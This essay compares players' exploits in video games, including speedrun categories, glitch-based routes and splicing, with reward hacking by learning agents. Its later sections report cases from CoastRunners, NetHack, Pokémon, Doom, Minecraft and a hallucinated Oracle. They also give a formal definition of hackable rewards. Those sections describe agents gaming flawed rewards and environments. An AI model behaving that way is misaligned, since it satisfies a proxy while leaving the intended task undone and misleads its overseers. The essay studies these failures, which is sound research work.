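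According to Fedchun's (2026) review of *Optimizing Play*, Paul thinks single-player games escape the problem because one player's choices don't affect anyone else. Players of these games can't spoil them for others, but they can still make them boring for themselves, as *Morrowind* players did when they ran into walls to raise their skills.

### When the search is the fun

Many players would say that min-maxing doesn't spoil a game. Taylor (2003), in *Power Gamers Just Want to Have Fun?*, interviewed and observed devoted players of *EverQuest*, an online role-playing game, and found that they considered their efficient way of playing reasonable and pleasurable. They studied the game's mechanics and their own failures, and wrote up their methods for others. Outsiders thought it looked like work. One player described a 14-hour session to reach level 50 and said he was going "snowblind" by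 the end. Asked whether he had enjoyed it, he said he would still rather have been doing that than other things, and that "it's going to be fun when I get there".

That answer supports efficient play less than it seems to, because the fun he describes comes at the end of the 14 hours. Taylor's better evidence is that power gamers enjoyed working out the game's mechanics, and Paul found the same among theorycrafters. A mathematician, for instance, told other players that he completely understood enjoying the calculations.

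Some *Pac-Man* players discovered that they could memorise routes through the maze instead of reacting to the ghosts. *Breaking the Rules* reports that others thought this violated the spirit of the game, while those who learned the patterns thought it was a better and more demanding way to play.

Koster and the power gamers disagree less than they seem to, because players learn by working out the best strategy but not by repeating it for the hundredth time. Ghostcrawler, a designer at Blizzard, seems to have understood this. In 2009 he published the exact formula for one of the statistics in *World of Warcraft*, and a player complained that hours of testing had been worthless. Ghostcrawler replied that this was one reason Blizzard seldom released its formulas. He said that "Theorycrafting is dead" when everything is known for certain, and that players might stop experimenting if they expected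 to be given the answers.

Most players never do the experiments, however. The main theorycraft forum had almost half a million readers a month, which Paul put at about 5% of the people playing *World of Warcraft*. Only some of those readers did any of the mathematics, and the rest could copy the results. One player who said he was no theorycrafter used the standard build because doing the most damage mattered more to him than how he liked to play. Players like him follow the routine without making the discoveries that made it fun for somebody else, and they may not have much choice if their guild insists on the standard build.

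Players can keep optimising some games without running out of new strategies. Fedchun points to two old games that Paul himself discusses, *Tetris* and *Super Smash Bros. Melee*. *Tetris* players are still finding techniques that raise their scores. *Melee*, a fighting game from 2001, has never had an update, yet players sometimes discover that a character they had long dismissed is strong when used in a new way. Fedchun argues that although the rules of *Melee* may be finite, its players keep bringing new ideas. This works best when opponents can answer a new strategy with another one, but lumberjacking in *Civilization III* exploits a forest, which can't respond.

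David Sirlin, who writes about competitive games, sees no reason for a player to care what the designer intended. In *How Far Should You Go to Win?* he writes of the expert that "the player knows only moves that lead to winning and moves that don't." This could almost describe the agent in CoastRunners, with points in place of winning. But an expert has to learn to think this way and can stop when the tournament ends. Johnson says the players who covered the map with tiny cities always knew they were breaking the game, even when they couldn't stop. Their boredom at least gave them a reason to try, which the agent didn't have.

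## Speedrunning and the rules its players write

Speedrunners ignore whatever a game rewards and race to its ending. Players who cover a map with tiny cities are still chasing something the designer offered them, but speedrunners invent their own objective, so they have to agree on when the clock starts, what counts as the ending and what a player may do on the way. They have been arguing about these rules since the 1990s.

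### Timing and checking a run

Runners seldom race side by side. Hemmingsen (2020), in *Code is Law*, describes how they play alone, as many times as they have the patience for, and compete through online leaderboards where only the best time counts. The margins can be tiny. When Hemmingsen wrote, 150 milliseconds covered the three fastest times for the original *Super Mario Bros.*

A game's own clock can be badly wrong. *Super Mario 64* includes a race against a turtle called Koopa the Quick, and *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024) explains how to finish it in zero seconds by that clock. The race begins when Mario comes near the turtle, but if he is in the air, the clock does not start until he lands. A player can fire him from cannon to cannon until he comes down at the finish.

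Barnabé (2021), in *The Transformative Power of Speedrun*, analyses a run of *Pokémon Green* that lasts just over four minutes on video but three seconds by the game's timer. The site that published the run used the game's timer, so the runner first deleted an old saved game that would have made the timer start sooner. Most communities use the length of the video, which Barnabé says they consider fairer. Video timing can favour people with fast computers, because their games load more quickly. Many communities therefore stop the clock during loading screens, according to *Born to Run*, Brewer's (2017) master's thesis on cheating among speedrunners.

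The video also serves as proof of the run, so moderators, who are usually experienced runners of the same game, watch each submission before accepting it. Among other things, they look for splicing, which means joining pieces of several attempts and passing off the result as a single run. Joins are easy to hide in a loading screen or a moment of silence, so moderators sometimes examine the audio waveform for jumps.

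### Any%, 100% and glitchless

Most games have several leaderboards, one for each category of run. Groß, Zühlke and Naujoks (2021), in *Automating Speedrun Routing*, describe the three most common categories, including any% and 100%. In any%, the player gets from an agreed start to an agreed ending by any means the community's general rules allow, even if that skips most of the game. In 100%, the player must complete everything before finishing, which requires a definition of "everything". If the game displays a completion percentage, runners usually use that.

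Glitchless runs look the most like ordinary play, but the name is misleading. Since people can't agree on what a glitch is, each community writes its own list of permitted or forbidden techniques. Brewer found that some of these categories do exclude glitches, but Hemmingsen knows of none that excludes even most of them. He points to *Morrowind*, a game with nearly 450 quests, where the record in the "No Major Glitches" category stood at 4 minutes and 56 seconds.

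### Routes and recorded inputs

Before a run, players plan a route, the order in which they will visit places, collect items and fight enemies. The order matters because one event often makes another possible or quicker. In the *Mega Man* games, for instance, clearing a stage gives the player a new power that can speed up later stages. With eight stages to choose from, there are

8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 40,320

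possible orders. Groß and colleagues report a proof by Lafond that even a simplified version of this problem is hard in the technical sense, so nobody expects to find a method that is always fast. Programs can still find good routes. A runner called JaV used one to choose the order of checkpoints in the racing game *TrackMania Nations Forever*, then test-drove its suggestions and discarded the implausible ones. The result improved on the leaderboard times, which Groß and colleagues say is rare.

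Some of the biggest time savings come from sequence breaking, which means doing things out of the intended order or skipping steps the designers thought were compulsory. The term dates from 2003, when Steven Banks reported collecting two items in *Metroid Prime* without first fighting the boss meant to block the way. Forward and colleagues describe a sequence break in *Super Mario 64* that relies on a rabbit. While Mario carries the rabbit, the game checks that he is in an allowed position. When he puts it down, the game shifts him back a few pixels without checking again. If his back is against a locked door, this can move him through it.

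To make a tool-assisted speedrun, or TAS, a player runs the game in an emulator, a program that imitates a console, and advances it one frame at a time, choosing the inputs for each frame and going back whenever something better might be possible. The emulator then plays the recording at normal speed. These runs don't compete with human ones, but human runners study them to see what can be done. Hemmingsen says that runners have often spent months learning tricks that people had thought were possible only in a TAS.

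### How players made Super Mario World show its ending

In *Super Mario World*, a 1990 Nintendo game, Mario can ride a dinosaur called Yoshi, who catches things with his tongue and eats them. Someone noticed that if Mario touches a coin just as Yoshi's tongue catches it, Mario gets the coin and the tongue is left empty. If an enemy appears at that moment, it can end up on the tongue, even if Yoshi isn't supposed to be able to eat it. Eating one such enemy, a Chargin' Chuck, made the game crash.

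The "fastest crash" began as a joke. Masterjun, who makes tool-assisted speedruns, submitted a run of just under 42 seconds for April Fools' Day. TASVideos, the site that publishes these runs, rejected it because the goal was uninteresting. In the discussion, another member mentioned that his game had recently frozen when something hit Yoshi near a berry, and Masterjun used that remark to work out a faster crash.

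TAS authors also knew of other ways to reach the ending early. According to TASVideos, a player called anta posted a recording of a new glitch with notes in Japanese, and the others had to work out what was happening in it. A run from TASVideos (2013) reached the credits by moving objects around, but it needed eight controllers. Then Masterjun (2014), in *Submission #4315*, turned the Chuck crash into a way to finish the game in 41.98 seconds.

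When Yoshi eats a mushroom, Mario gets its effect. The game applies an effect this way whenever the thing Yoshi has eaten carries a certain marker. The Chuck has this marker too, apparently by accident, but it normally does no harm because a second marker makes Yoshi's tongue pass through him. The coin trick bypasses the second marker, so Yoshi swallows the Chuck, and the game looks up the code that gives Mario the Chuck's effect. Nobody wrote that code, so the game gets a meaningless address in memory, and the processor goes there for its next instruction.

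A game's instructions are stored in memory as numbers, and so are Mario's position and the state of each button. The processor executes whatever numbers are at the address it has reached. If a glitch sends it to data instead of code, the game usually crashes, but a player who can control the numbers there can write a short program.

Hackaday's *Reprogramming Super Mario World from Inside* (2015) explains how the runner SethBling did this by hand on a real console. The game keeps a table of its objects' horizontal positions. SethBling moved several objects to exact spots so that the numbers in the table, read as instructions, would make the console jump to the credits. He then used the coin trick to make the processor read the table. Hackaday credits the method to another player, Jeffw356, although Masterjun's run had already used the Chuck.

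Masterjun's version used the buttons instead. The console stores the state of eight of a controller's buttons as a single number, adding 1 when Right is pressed, 2 for Left, 4 for Down, 8 for Up, 16 for Start and higher values for the other three. On one frame of Masterjun's recording, Up and Left are pressed together, making 10, which the processor reads as an instruction to shift a number's binary digits one place to the left. On the next frame, Start and Up make 24, a setting the ending requires, and two frames later Up alone makes 8, which selects the right cutscene. The last instruction returns the processor to the game's normal program, and the credits roll.

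Getting the processor to read the buttons took extraordinary luck. The meaningless address is in a region with no memory behind it, where the console reuses the last number that passed along its wiring. In *Submission #6432*, Doomsday31415, BrunoVisnadi and Masterjun (2019) trace the long string of accidental instructions that leads from there to the controllers, and call one step a miracle. They also shortened the button program from five frames to three and cut the run to 41.68 seconds. Two-frame versions worked in an emulator, but none worked on a real console, so they kept to three.

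SethBling's first run took just under six minutes. Kotaku Australia's *People Can Now Beat Super Mario World In Less Than A Minute* reports that he later finished in under 55 seconds with a different set-up. By June 2020, according to Forward and colleagues, the human record was 41 seconds. The TAS time is about the same, but the two may not be directly comparable, because TAS times cover the whole recording and a leaderboard can start its clock later. Even so, people had learned to do by hand what had seemed nearly impossible.

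Forward and colleagues found that glitch hunters mostly take games apart to see how they work, try to recreate glitches that others have reported, or repeat the same actions in case something goes wrong. In *The Wind Waker*, players suspected for years that they could get past a certain barrier. Somebody eventually did it by accident, and it took several more years before anyone could do it again.

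### Code as physics

Many people who watch a run like this say the player hasn't beaten the game. One of Hackaday's readers compared it to claiming a land speed record after reprogramming the speedometer. Hemmingsen thinks such complaints confuse two meanings of "law". Runners often behave as if the code were the law and anything it allows were permissible, but he argues that it resembles a law of nature, not a rule. Gravity, for example, determines what happens when somebody jumps but doesn't permit or forbid the jump.

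Hemmingsen's main comparison is with the Fosbury Flop. Until Dick Fosbury went over the bar backwards in the 1960s, high jumpers had not thought of doing so. He broke no rule and used the same physics as everyone else, and his technique worked so well that jumpers now have to use it to be competitive. Hemmingsen argues that a speedrunner who slips through a wall has done the same kind of thing, and that it looks more like cheating only because programmers can't make their worlds as consistent as the real one, where a rugby player will never find a way to walk through an opponent.

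An obvious objection is that the high jump's organizers only wanted athletes to get over the bar, whereas Nintendo wanted players to rescue a princess. Hemmingsen replies that Nintendo didn't make the rules of speedrunning. He sees a game's programmers as more like the builders of a swimming pool, and the runners decide what to do in it. When a developer releases an update they dislike, runners can require everyone to use an older version.

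This answers the complaint about the speedometer, at least for any%. Runners agreed that reaching the credits would count as finishing, and SethBling reached them. But runners do forbid some tricks, and if the code is only physics, it doesn't determine which ones a race should allow.

### What runners forbid

Hemmingsen lists four kinds of forbidden action: modifying the hardware, modifying the code, deceiving the judges and using cheat codes. He infers from these bans that runners value subversion most, which means playing against the designers' intentions or without regard for them. They value the community's collective knowledge of how a game works second, and individual skill third.

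Hemmingsen argues for this order starting with skill, which he ranks lowest. Skill clearly matters. A *Super Mario Bros.* runner called darbian estimated that he had finished fewer than 2% of his 14,000 attempts, and runners ban controllers that repeat button presses automatically. But skill can't come first, because runners accept glitches that remove most of the need for it. In *Grand Theft Auto: Vice City*, a glitch that lets the player jump to the credits cut the any% record from about 53 minutes to 12. Runners accepted the glitch, and Hemmingsen concludes that knowledge outranks skill.

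The ban on cheat codes then needs explaining, since they also require knowledge and belong to the game's code. In *Grand Theft Auto IV*, the player can restore health and ammunition by dialing a number on the character's phone, and every category bans it. Yet runners of *Ocarina of Time* may use a glitch that makes Link practically invincible. Hemmingsen argues that the two differ because the programmers put the phone number there on purpose, so using it subverts nothing. Subversion must therefore matter more than knowledge.

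The ban on hardware modification is harder to fit into this ranking. Lifting one side of an *Ocarina of Time* cartridge in its slot can cause glitches that help the runner. Doing so takes knowledge and subverts what Nintendo intended, but runners forbid it. They also forbid displaying the contents of the game's memory during a run, which would show them more about the game than they could otherwise see. Hemmingsen could reply that he means knowledge acquired beforehand and subversion carried out through the controller. But then runners have already fixed how a player may interact with the game before any of his three values applies.

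The boundary isn't always obvious, either. For his run of under a minute, SethBling plugged in four controllers using two adapters and left certain buttons held down. He hadn't modified the console, but he wasn't using the controllers to play in any ordinary sense.

Some permitted shortcuts are a problem for the top of the ranking. In *Super Mario Bros.*, Nintendo hid pipes that let players skip several worlds at a time, and record runs use them. Runners also play some games in Japanese or Chinese, even if they can't read the language, because the text is shorter and finishes scrolling sooner. The designers provided both the pipes and the languages, so a rule against intended help on the grounds that it subverts nothing doesn't easily explain why runners can use warp pipes but not cheat codes.

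Brewer suggests a simpler reason for banning cheat codes: runs using them would be no fun to watch. That better explains why the pipes are allowed, since reaching them quickly still takes good play. It doesn't explain everything, because people differ over what is fun. One of Brewer's interviewees found runs that skip 80% of a game rather boring.

### Cheating among runners

Brewer studied how runners came to treat some behaviour as cheating when they accepted so much that other players would object to. He interviewed six runners, three of whom were also moderators, and analysed 45 discussion threads, 40 of them from Reddit. Most runners considered glitches part of the craft, though one interviewee, who had once thought of them as cheating, called the matter a bit of a grey area. Runners did consider it cheating to change a game's code or fix the outcome of events that should be random. Other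 rules varied by game. Most communities forbade scripts that perform a series of actions at the touch of one key, but those for the *Half-Life* games allowed them.

The runners told Brewer that cheating was rare, but some of their own stories cast doubt on this. One recalled that in 2013 the record for collecting 16 stars in *Super Mario 64* was 15:31, until somebody beat it with 15:22. A year or two later, the community found that both runs were spliced. An older 18-minute run on another site was also spliced. Another interviewee described someone who took the third-place video from a *Spyro 2* leaderboard, sped it up by 20% and submitted it in a different category. Moderators can count only the cheats they catch, so their impression is weak evidence that cheating is rare.

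Brewer explains the acceptance of glitches with a theory from criminology, in which offenders "neutralise" a rule by persuading themselves that it doesn't apply in their case. The theory seems a poor fit, because offenders who make excuses usually accept the rule to some extent, while runners who use a permitted glitch aren't breaking one. It would suit a runner who spliced a video and told himself that everyone did it.

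Brewer contacted 27 people and interviewed six, who were all men between 18 and 26. He isn't a runner and did all the analysis alone. His account of individual communities' rules is stronger evidence, because he could read their arguments and see what they decided.

### Rewriting the objective

The best example in Brewer's thesis is a debate over text boxes in *Pokémon Red* and *Blue*. Players found that speaking to the owner of a bicycle shop in a certain way made text that normally scrolled across the screen appear all at once, until they opened a menu or reached certain dialogue. This saved a good deal of time, but nobody was sure whether it was a glitch. In 2015, members of the game's speedrunning site debated the trick over 35 posts, and the site's staff found that most of those members wanted to allow it.

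Months later they had to decide whether it belonged in glitchless runs. The moderators asked members to vote on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and the majority said no. The moderators kept the trick out of glitchless runs and created a new category, "No Major Glitches", for people who wanted to keep using it.

When a glitch let *Vice City* runners jump to the credits and skip most of the game, they added a category that bans it but left the any% records standing. Hemmingsen compares this with swimming, where the front crawl proved faster than the breaststroke, and the sport gave breaststroke its own races instead of banning the crawl. A TASVideos judge also used a new "ram corruption" category to accept the first *Super Mario World* run that reached the ending early.

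These decisions aren't always fully democratic. Brewer found that well-known runners had more influence than others. One of the two administrators who started the *Pokémon* debate had more than 100,000 followers on the streaming site Twitch. The *Ocarina of Time* moderators asked a group of expert players to write their glitchless rules instead of holding a general vote. People who know a game well enough to define its glitches have probably spent years using them. The moderators admit that the rules aren't perfect.

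Speedrunners both write specifications and exploit them. A category is a short written objective, and the runners who wrote it then compete to satisfy it as quickly as possible. Any% requires only that the player reach the ending, and runners soon discover how little of the game that can involve. If they don't like what they find, they have to write a better rule themselves, and they then look for ways around that too. Barnabé calls this a kind of collective game design that doesn't change the game's code.

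Whether a run counts as specification gaming depends on whose specification it is. A *Super Mario World* run that goes straight to the credits defeats Nintendo's purpose, but it does what the any% community asked for. A spliced video only appears to satisfy the community's rules.

Runners sometimes write an objective so that they can use exploits they like. In *Submission #9593*, Oddboo (2025) regretted that few of the many interesting glitches in *Super Mario World* were useful in a speedrun, and devised a new set of rules called "unintended exits" to make more use of them.

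## How learning agents exploit games

A learning agent can find the same sort of exploit as a speedrunner without any idea that the game's designer intended anything. Speedrunners look for exploits on purpose, and they can usually explain what the designer intended and how their trick gets around it.

### Trial and error

An agent has to vary its behaviour to find an exploit. If an unusual action scores well, training makes the agent more likely to repeat it. This process of trial and adjustment often repeats millions of times.

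Some invented numbers show how quickly this can work. Suppose an agent like the one in CoastRunners races properly on 99 runs out of 100. Its steering is still partly random, so on the remaining run it happens to go round in a loop. Racing scores 100 points and looping scores 120. Suppose too that after each round of training, the agent's odds of looping instead of racing grow in proportion to the points, which means multiplying them by 120/100, or 1.2. After n rounds the odds are

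(1/99) × 1.2ⁿ

Looping overtakes racing in the 26th round, and after 50 rounds the agent loops about 99 times in 100.

Real training algorithms are more complicated, but the agent still never has to work out that looping earns more reward. If the odds of looping had started at zero, they would have stayed there, because this kind of training can only strengthen behavior the agent has tried.

### Flawed rewards and flawed environments

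In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 stories of AI systems surprising the people who built them, most told first-hand by the researchers involved. They divide reward hacking into two overlapping classes. In one, the reward is flawed, so the agent can score well by doing something the designer didn't want. In the other, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment (the game or simulation the agent acts in) has a bug or gap that lets the agent skip the challenge.

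Flawed rewards resemble the conditions that produce degenerate strategies in games, because everything works as it should but the behaviour that earns the most reward isn't the intended one. Flawed environments are more like games with glitches.

The match is loose, though. A strategy is degenerate because it crowds out other play, whereas a reward is flawed because it differs from the goal, whether or not other play suffers. The flaw may also be in something the researchers added, which ordinary players would never encounter. The two classes also overlap, as Dharna and colleagues admit, because the reward and the environment define the task together. They put one case involving the strategy game StarCraft II under flawed environments because the researchers repaired the environment, and say it would have belonged under flawed rewards if the researchers had added a penalty to the reward instead.

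The collection includes these stories because they are surprising, so they can't show how often agents behave this way, but they are better evidence of how it happens. The experiments below date from 2018 to 2024, and their agents are far weaker than today's.

### Camping in NetHack

NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game where the player must descend about 50 levels, find an amulet and carry it back to the surface. A player who dies starts again in a new dungeon. Winning is too rare to train on, so researchers usually train agents on the game's score, which goes up when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced the standard software for this research, questioned whether the score would be enough to teach an agent to win.

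*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition that ranked entries by the number of games won and then by median score. No entry came close to winning a game, so the median decided the ranking. Entrants had to play every type of character, including weak ones such as the Tourist, so a good median depended on keeping weak characters alive. Many entries stayed on the top levels, where the monsters are less dangerous, and gave up on the amulet. This probably also explains why so many of their characters starved, because a player who doesn't explore runs out of food. The top-ranked entry had a median score of 5,300 points, while winning games by humans average 6.98 million.

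Dharna and colleagues write that the agents learned to camp on the early levels and didn't know that this was undesirable. The competition report makes that doubtful for at least some of them. The top three entries were handwritten programs that used no learning. RAPH, the best entry with a neural network, was among those that stayed on the first level, but its network had learned only how to fight, and its programmers had written the rules for exploring. Hambro and colleagues describe staying on the early levels as intentional and say that many teams "indulged in strategies" that raised the score at the expense of progress. So this is a good example of Goodhart's law, but some of those who pursued the score were people who knew about the amulet.

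The same score can also produce the opposite fault. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on NetHack's score, and it rushed down into the dungeon for the points and gold on each new level before it was strong enough to survive there. A designer can therefore know that a reward is flawed without knowing which exploit to expect. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still uses the score for training but reports a separate measure of progress alongside it.

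### Watching the water in Pokémon

*Pokémon Red* is hard for a learning agent because it may take tens of thousands of actions to reach an important event, such as winning a badge. In a 2024 account, Peter Whidden described how he tried to solve this by also rewarding the agent for exploring. His program stored small copies of the screens the agent had already seen. Whenever the current screen differed enough from all of them, the agent earned a reward and the program stored the new screen.

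This worked well at first, and the agent soon learned to leave its starting room. But it then got stuck in a part of the first town with animated water, flowers and people walking about, because their combined movements kept producing "new" screens. Standing there earned more reward than going on to the next town. Whidden fixed the problem by requiring screens to differ more before they counted as new.

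The agent behaved much like a player who stays in a cave to kill the same weak enemy over and over. But Nintendo's game doesn't award points for looking at flowers. Whidden had added the flawed reward himself, and it was poorly suited to the game.

### Putting out fireballs in Doom

Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) describes an agent that practised part of the shooting game Doom in a learned simulation instead of the game itself. To build the simulation, Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 attempts made with random actions and trained neural networks to predict what would happen after each action. The agent had to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters across a room, and its reward was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An evolutionary algorithm, which tries many versions of an agent and builds on the best of them, trained the agent.

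In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form anyway, the agent could make it disappear by moving in a certain way. Neither trick exists in the real Doom. The model only imitated the game and made mistakes in situations unlike the ones it had learned from, so the agent could do well by steering towards those situations. The agent's controller could also read the model's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to access to a game engine's memory. Speedrunners ban even displaying the game's memory during a run.

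Making the model's predictions more random fixed this, because a trick that worked once might fail the next time. With low randomness, agents survived for an average of 2,060 steps in the model but only 196 in the real game, where an agent acting at random survived for 210. With more randomness, they averaged 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game, above the 750 required to solve the task. Too much randomness made the model so difficult that the agents learned less.

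Some of the poor results did not come from exploits. At the lowest setting, the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so the agent could get a nearly perfect score without learning to dodge.

Ha and Schmidhuber compare their agent to children who find a way to collect unlimited lives in a game. These children can finish a difficult game easily, but may miss the chance to learn the skills it was meant to teach. The comparison fits the result well, but the vanishing fireball is harder to call a glitch in the usual sense, because no programmer wrote the model's rules and it counts as unintended only by comparison with the real Doom.

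### Phantom items in Minecraft

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), OpenAI researchers trained a network to imitate people in about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new world. The pickaxe requires a long series of items, each needed for later ones, and the agent earned a reward for every item.

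According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent found a way to earn rewards for items it hadn't made. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory quickly enough, the item can appear in the inventory. The game doesn't count it as crafted and the player can't use it, but the reward function counted it. A phantom crafting table therefore earned the same reward as a real one, but the agent couldn't use it to make its first pickaxe.

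This is a glitch, but a person trying to make a pickaxe would have no use for it. It helped the agent only because the reward function checked the inventory, not what the agent had crafted. The researchers could have removed the exploit by fixing either the game or the reward. Dharna and colleagues put the case in a group for systems built on large, general-purpose models, separate from their two classes.

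They report that the researchers suspected phantom items were the main reason this agent never got near its goal. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* instead reports that the agent learned everything up to mining iron ore and making furnaces, and probably stalled because it was so unlikely to try smelting iron. The agent could not have got that far without a working crafting table, so the phantom items may have mostly slowed it down rather than stopped it.

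Before reinforcement learning, the researchers gave a second agent extra training on videos of the first few minutes of play, in which people make real crafting tables and simple tools. This agent didn't fall for the phantom items, and it made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of its attempts. Its reward reached about 25, compared with about 13 for the first agent.

### Hallucinating the Oracle in NetHack

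Klissarov and colleagues also gave their agents the harder task of finding the Oracle, a NetHack character who lives several levels down. The task's only reward was 50 points for reaching her, and an agent trained on that alone made no progress. So they added a second reward based on a language model's judgments of what counts as good play. They showed the language model messages from the game, such as "The door opens", in pairs and asked which was better. Then they trained a reward function to match its answers.

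With both rewards, the agent began to succeed, but it almost never left the first level. It stayed alive there for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed and ate it. In NetHack, a hallucinating character sees monsters change appearance. The agent then stood near another monster without attacking it, even if the monster attacked first, and eventually the monster might look like the Oracle. When it did, the software declared the task complete, because it checked only whether a character next to the agent appeared to be the Oracle.

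Dharna and colleagues give the success rate as 40%, while the 2023 version of *Motif* gives about 30%. Either rate was remarkable because no earlier method had made real progress on the task without copying human play. The method still succeeded, though less often, when Klissarov and colleagues stopped counting hallucinated Oracles.

Hallucination works in NetHack as its developers intended, so this was an exploit in the narrow sense and not a glitch. The mistake was in the check that researchers had added for the task, so the reward was at least as much at fault as the environment.

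### A score that is safe until somebody finds a trick

Skalse and colleagues give an exact definition of when a proxy can go wrong. Let J₁(π) be the average return of a policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its average return under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

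A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if the set contains two policies where one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. If no two policies in the set are like this, the pair of rewards is unhackable.

The boat race shows how this works. Suppose the designer cares only about racing and there are three possible policies:

| Policy | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|
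| Race | 1 | 100 |
| Loop | 0 | 120 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 |

If the agent can only race or idle, the score is safe, because racing has both the higher score and the higher true value. If the agent can also loop, the same scoring rule becomes hackable, because looping scores higher than racing but has a lower true value. Looping and idling don't create this conflict, because their true values are equal.

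A game can contain an exploit for years before players learn how to use it. The fastest time in *Grand Theft Auto: Vice City* was a fair measure of how quickly somebody could play through the story until runners found the glitch that jumps to the credits.

The definition is very strict because it counts every possible disagreement, including ones that wouldn't matter. Suppose looping were worth only 10 points. The score would then be safe with these three policies, but not if the agent could also choose between them at random. An agent that races half the time and idles the other half has a true value of 0.5 and a score of 50. One that races 48% of the time and loops for the rest has a true value of 0.48 and a score of 48 + 5.2 = 53.2. The second agent has a higher score but a lower true value, so the pair of measures is hackable. Yet an agent that always races beats both of them on both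 measures, and training that found the highest score would produce that agent.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If an agent may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. They acknowledge that their definition is conservative. It can guarantee that a proxy is safe for a limited set of policies, but knowing that a proxy is hackable isn't enough to predict whether training will go wrong.

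### How players search and how training searches

Whether an exploit is available in practice depends on who is looking for it, and training can look for a very long time. The Minecraft agents each played about 1.3 million episodes, which comes to more than 20 years of continuous play. If a trick happens by accident once in a million attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in N attempts is

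1 − (1 − 0.000001)ᴺ

That is about 73% for 1.3 million attempts, and about 1.4% for the 14,000 attempts that one *Super Mario Bros.* runner estimated he had made.

Thousands of people playing the same game can make up some of the gap in attempts between humans and a learning agent, but a community's main advantage is that players learn more from each accident. Glitch hunters try to reproduce one another's accidents and work out the cause, and they may then look for the same fault elsewhere. In training, one lucky success among a million failures may hardly change the agent's behavior.

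Players also remember things that earned them nothing, such as the crash in *Super Mario World* that later became a way to reach the credits. An agent rewarded only for reaching the credits would have had no reason to crash the game again. Rewards for novelty, like Whidden's, are partly meant to solve this problem, but his agent showed how they can create another.

Hambro and colleagues note that NetHack players often rely on the community's guides, and that it was unclear how to give the same knowledge to an agent trained by reinforcement learning. People who wrote bots by hand could put it in the code, and some earlier bots had made progress by exploiting bugs that NetHack's developers have since removed. The language model in *Motif* already contained some knowledge of NetHack, and a little of it reached the agent through the reward.

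That may be why its agent found the hallucination trick when others hadn't. The trick requires surviving for thousands of turns, killing the right monster, eating it, and then not fighting. An agent that dies early or attacks everything will almost never complete those steps by chance. The second reward taught the agent to survive, which made the trick possible. Dharna and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume an environment is free of exploits just because weaker methods haven't found any. Krakovna and colleagues had similarly argued in 2020 that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole, while a poorer one misses it and stays closer to what the designer wanted. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running robot that began to turn cartwheels under better training, and scored so much higher than earlier methods that it broke the simulator.

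But stronger search doesn't always lead to an exploit. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded their instructions to the language model without really changing the meaning, the agent learned to go down and find the real Oracle. In Minecraft, the better-prepared agent avoided the phantom items. A phantom crafting table gave one reward and nothing more, while a real one led to tools and further rewards, so an agent that could make those tools could get more reward by playing properly. Looping in the lagoon, by contrast, scored more than people did by racing, so a better algorithm would have given the agent no reason to stop.

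## How designers patch exploits and what follows

A game developer who learns of an exploit can remove it, change the reward for using it, punish the players who use it, adopt it as a feature, or do nothing. Blizzard tried punishing players who used WoW Glider. Nintendo never updated *Super Smash Bros. Melee*, so players can still use every trick the game shipped with.

Rocket jumping is a well-known exploit that later developers adopted. Players of *Quake*, a shooting game from 1996, fired rockets at their own feet so that the blast would throw them onto ledges they couldn't otherwise reach. They lost some health each time. In *Team Fortress 2*, rocket jumping is one of the main skills of a character called the Soldier, and the game includes a launcher that does no damage so that people can practise. A move like this stops being an exploit once a designer counts on it, even though players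 are doing the same thing as before.

Money can affect how a developer responds to an exploit. Backus recounts two bugs from research by Švelch. The developer patched the one that let players avoid paying, and called the other, which just made gathering materials easier, a feature. The patched bug also gave some players an unfair advantage over others and went against what people expected of normal play, so these two cases can't show whether the developer was protecting its income or its players.

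Researchers who train agents have similar choices. Dharna and colleagues write that a flawed reward generally calls for changing what earns reward, and a flawed environment for fixing a bug or adding a constraint. Punishment works differently for agents. A banned human player learns that the developer objects and loses access to the game, whereas a penalty for a learning agent is one more term in the total reward that training increases. If the exploit still earns more reward than the alternatives after the penalty, training will still reinforce it.

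### Closing the loot cave

The exploit that *Destiny* players found in a cave in September 2014 came from several rules that look harmless separately. *The loot cave* (2014) explains that enemies in an area called Skywatch came back six seconds after dying. The game stopped them from reappearing if a player stood too close, but not if a player could see the spot, so people could stand at a distance and keep shooting into the cave. Any enemy, however weak, could drop "legendary" equipment, and beyond level 20 better equipment was the only way to advance. The game also let strangers meet in public areas, and they quickly formed firing lines.

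Bungie, the developer of *Destiny*, could have changed any of these rules. About a week after the cave became widely known, it chose to lengthen the time before enemies returned, from six seconds to 40. According to Brown (2014), it made the same change to every cave in the game's Earth setting. Enemies had been returning every ten seconds in three of the other caves and every 20 in a fourth, so players could have moved to one of those if Bungie had slowed only the famous one.

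Bungie seemed rather fond of the Loot Cave it was closing. It praised how quickly players had organised themselves, but didn't want them "shooting at a black hole for hours on end", according to Engadget's *Bungie closes Destiny's 'Loot Cave,' discusses future fixes* (2014). It also planned to give more rewards for completing activities, which would make the intended way of playing more attractive.

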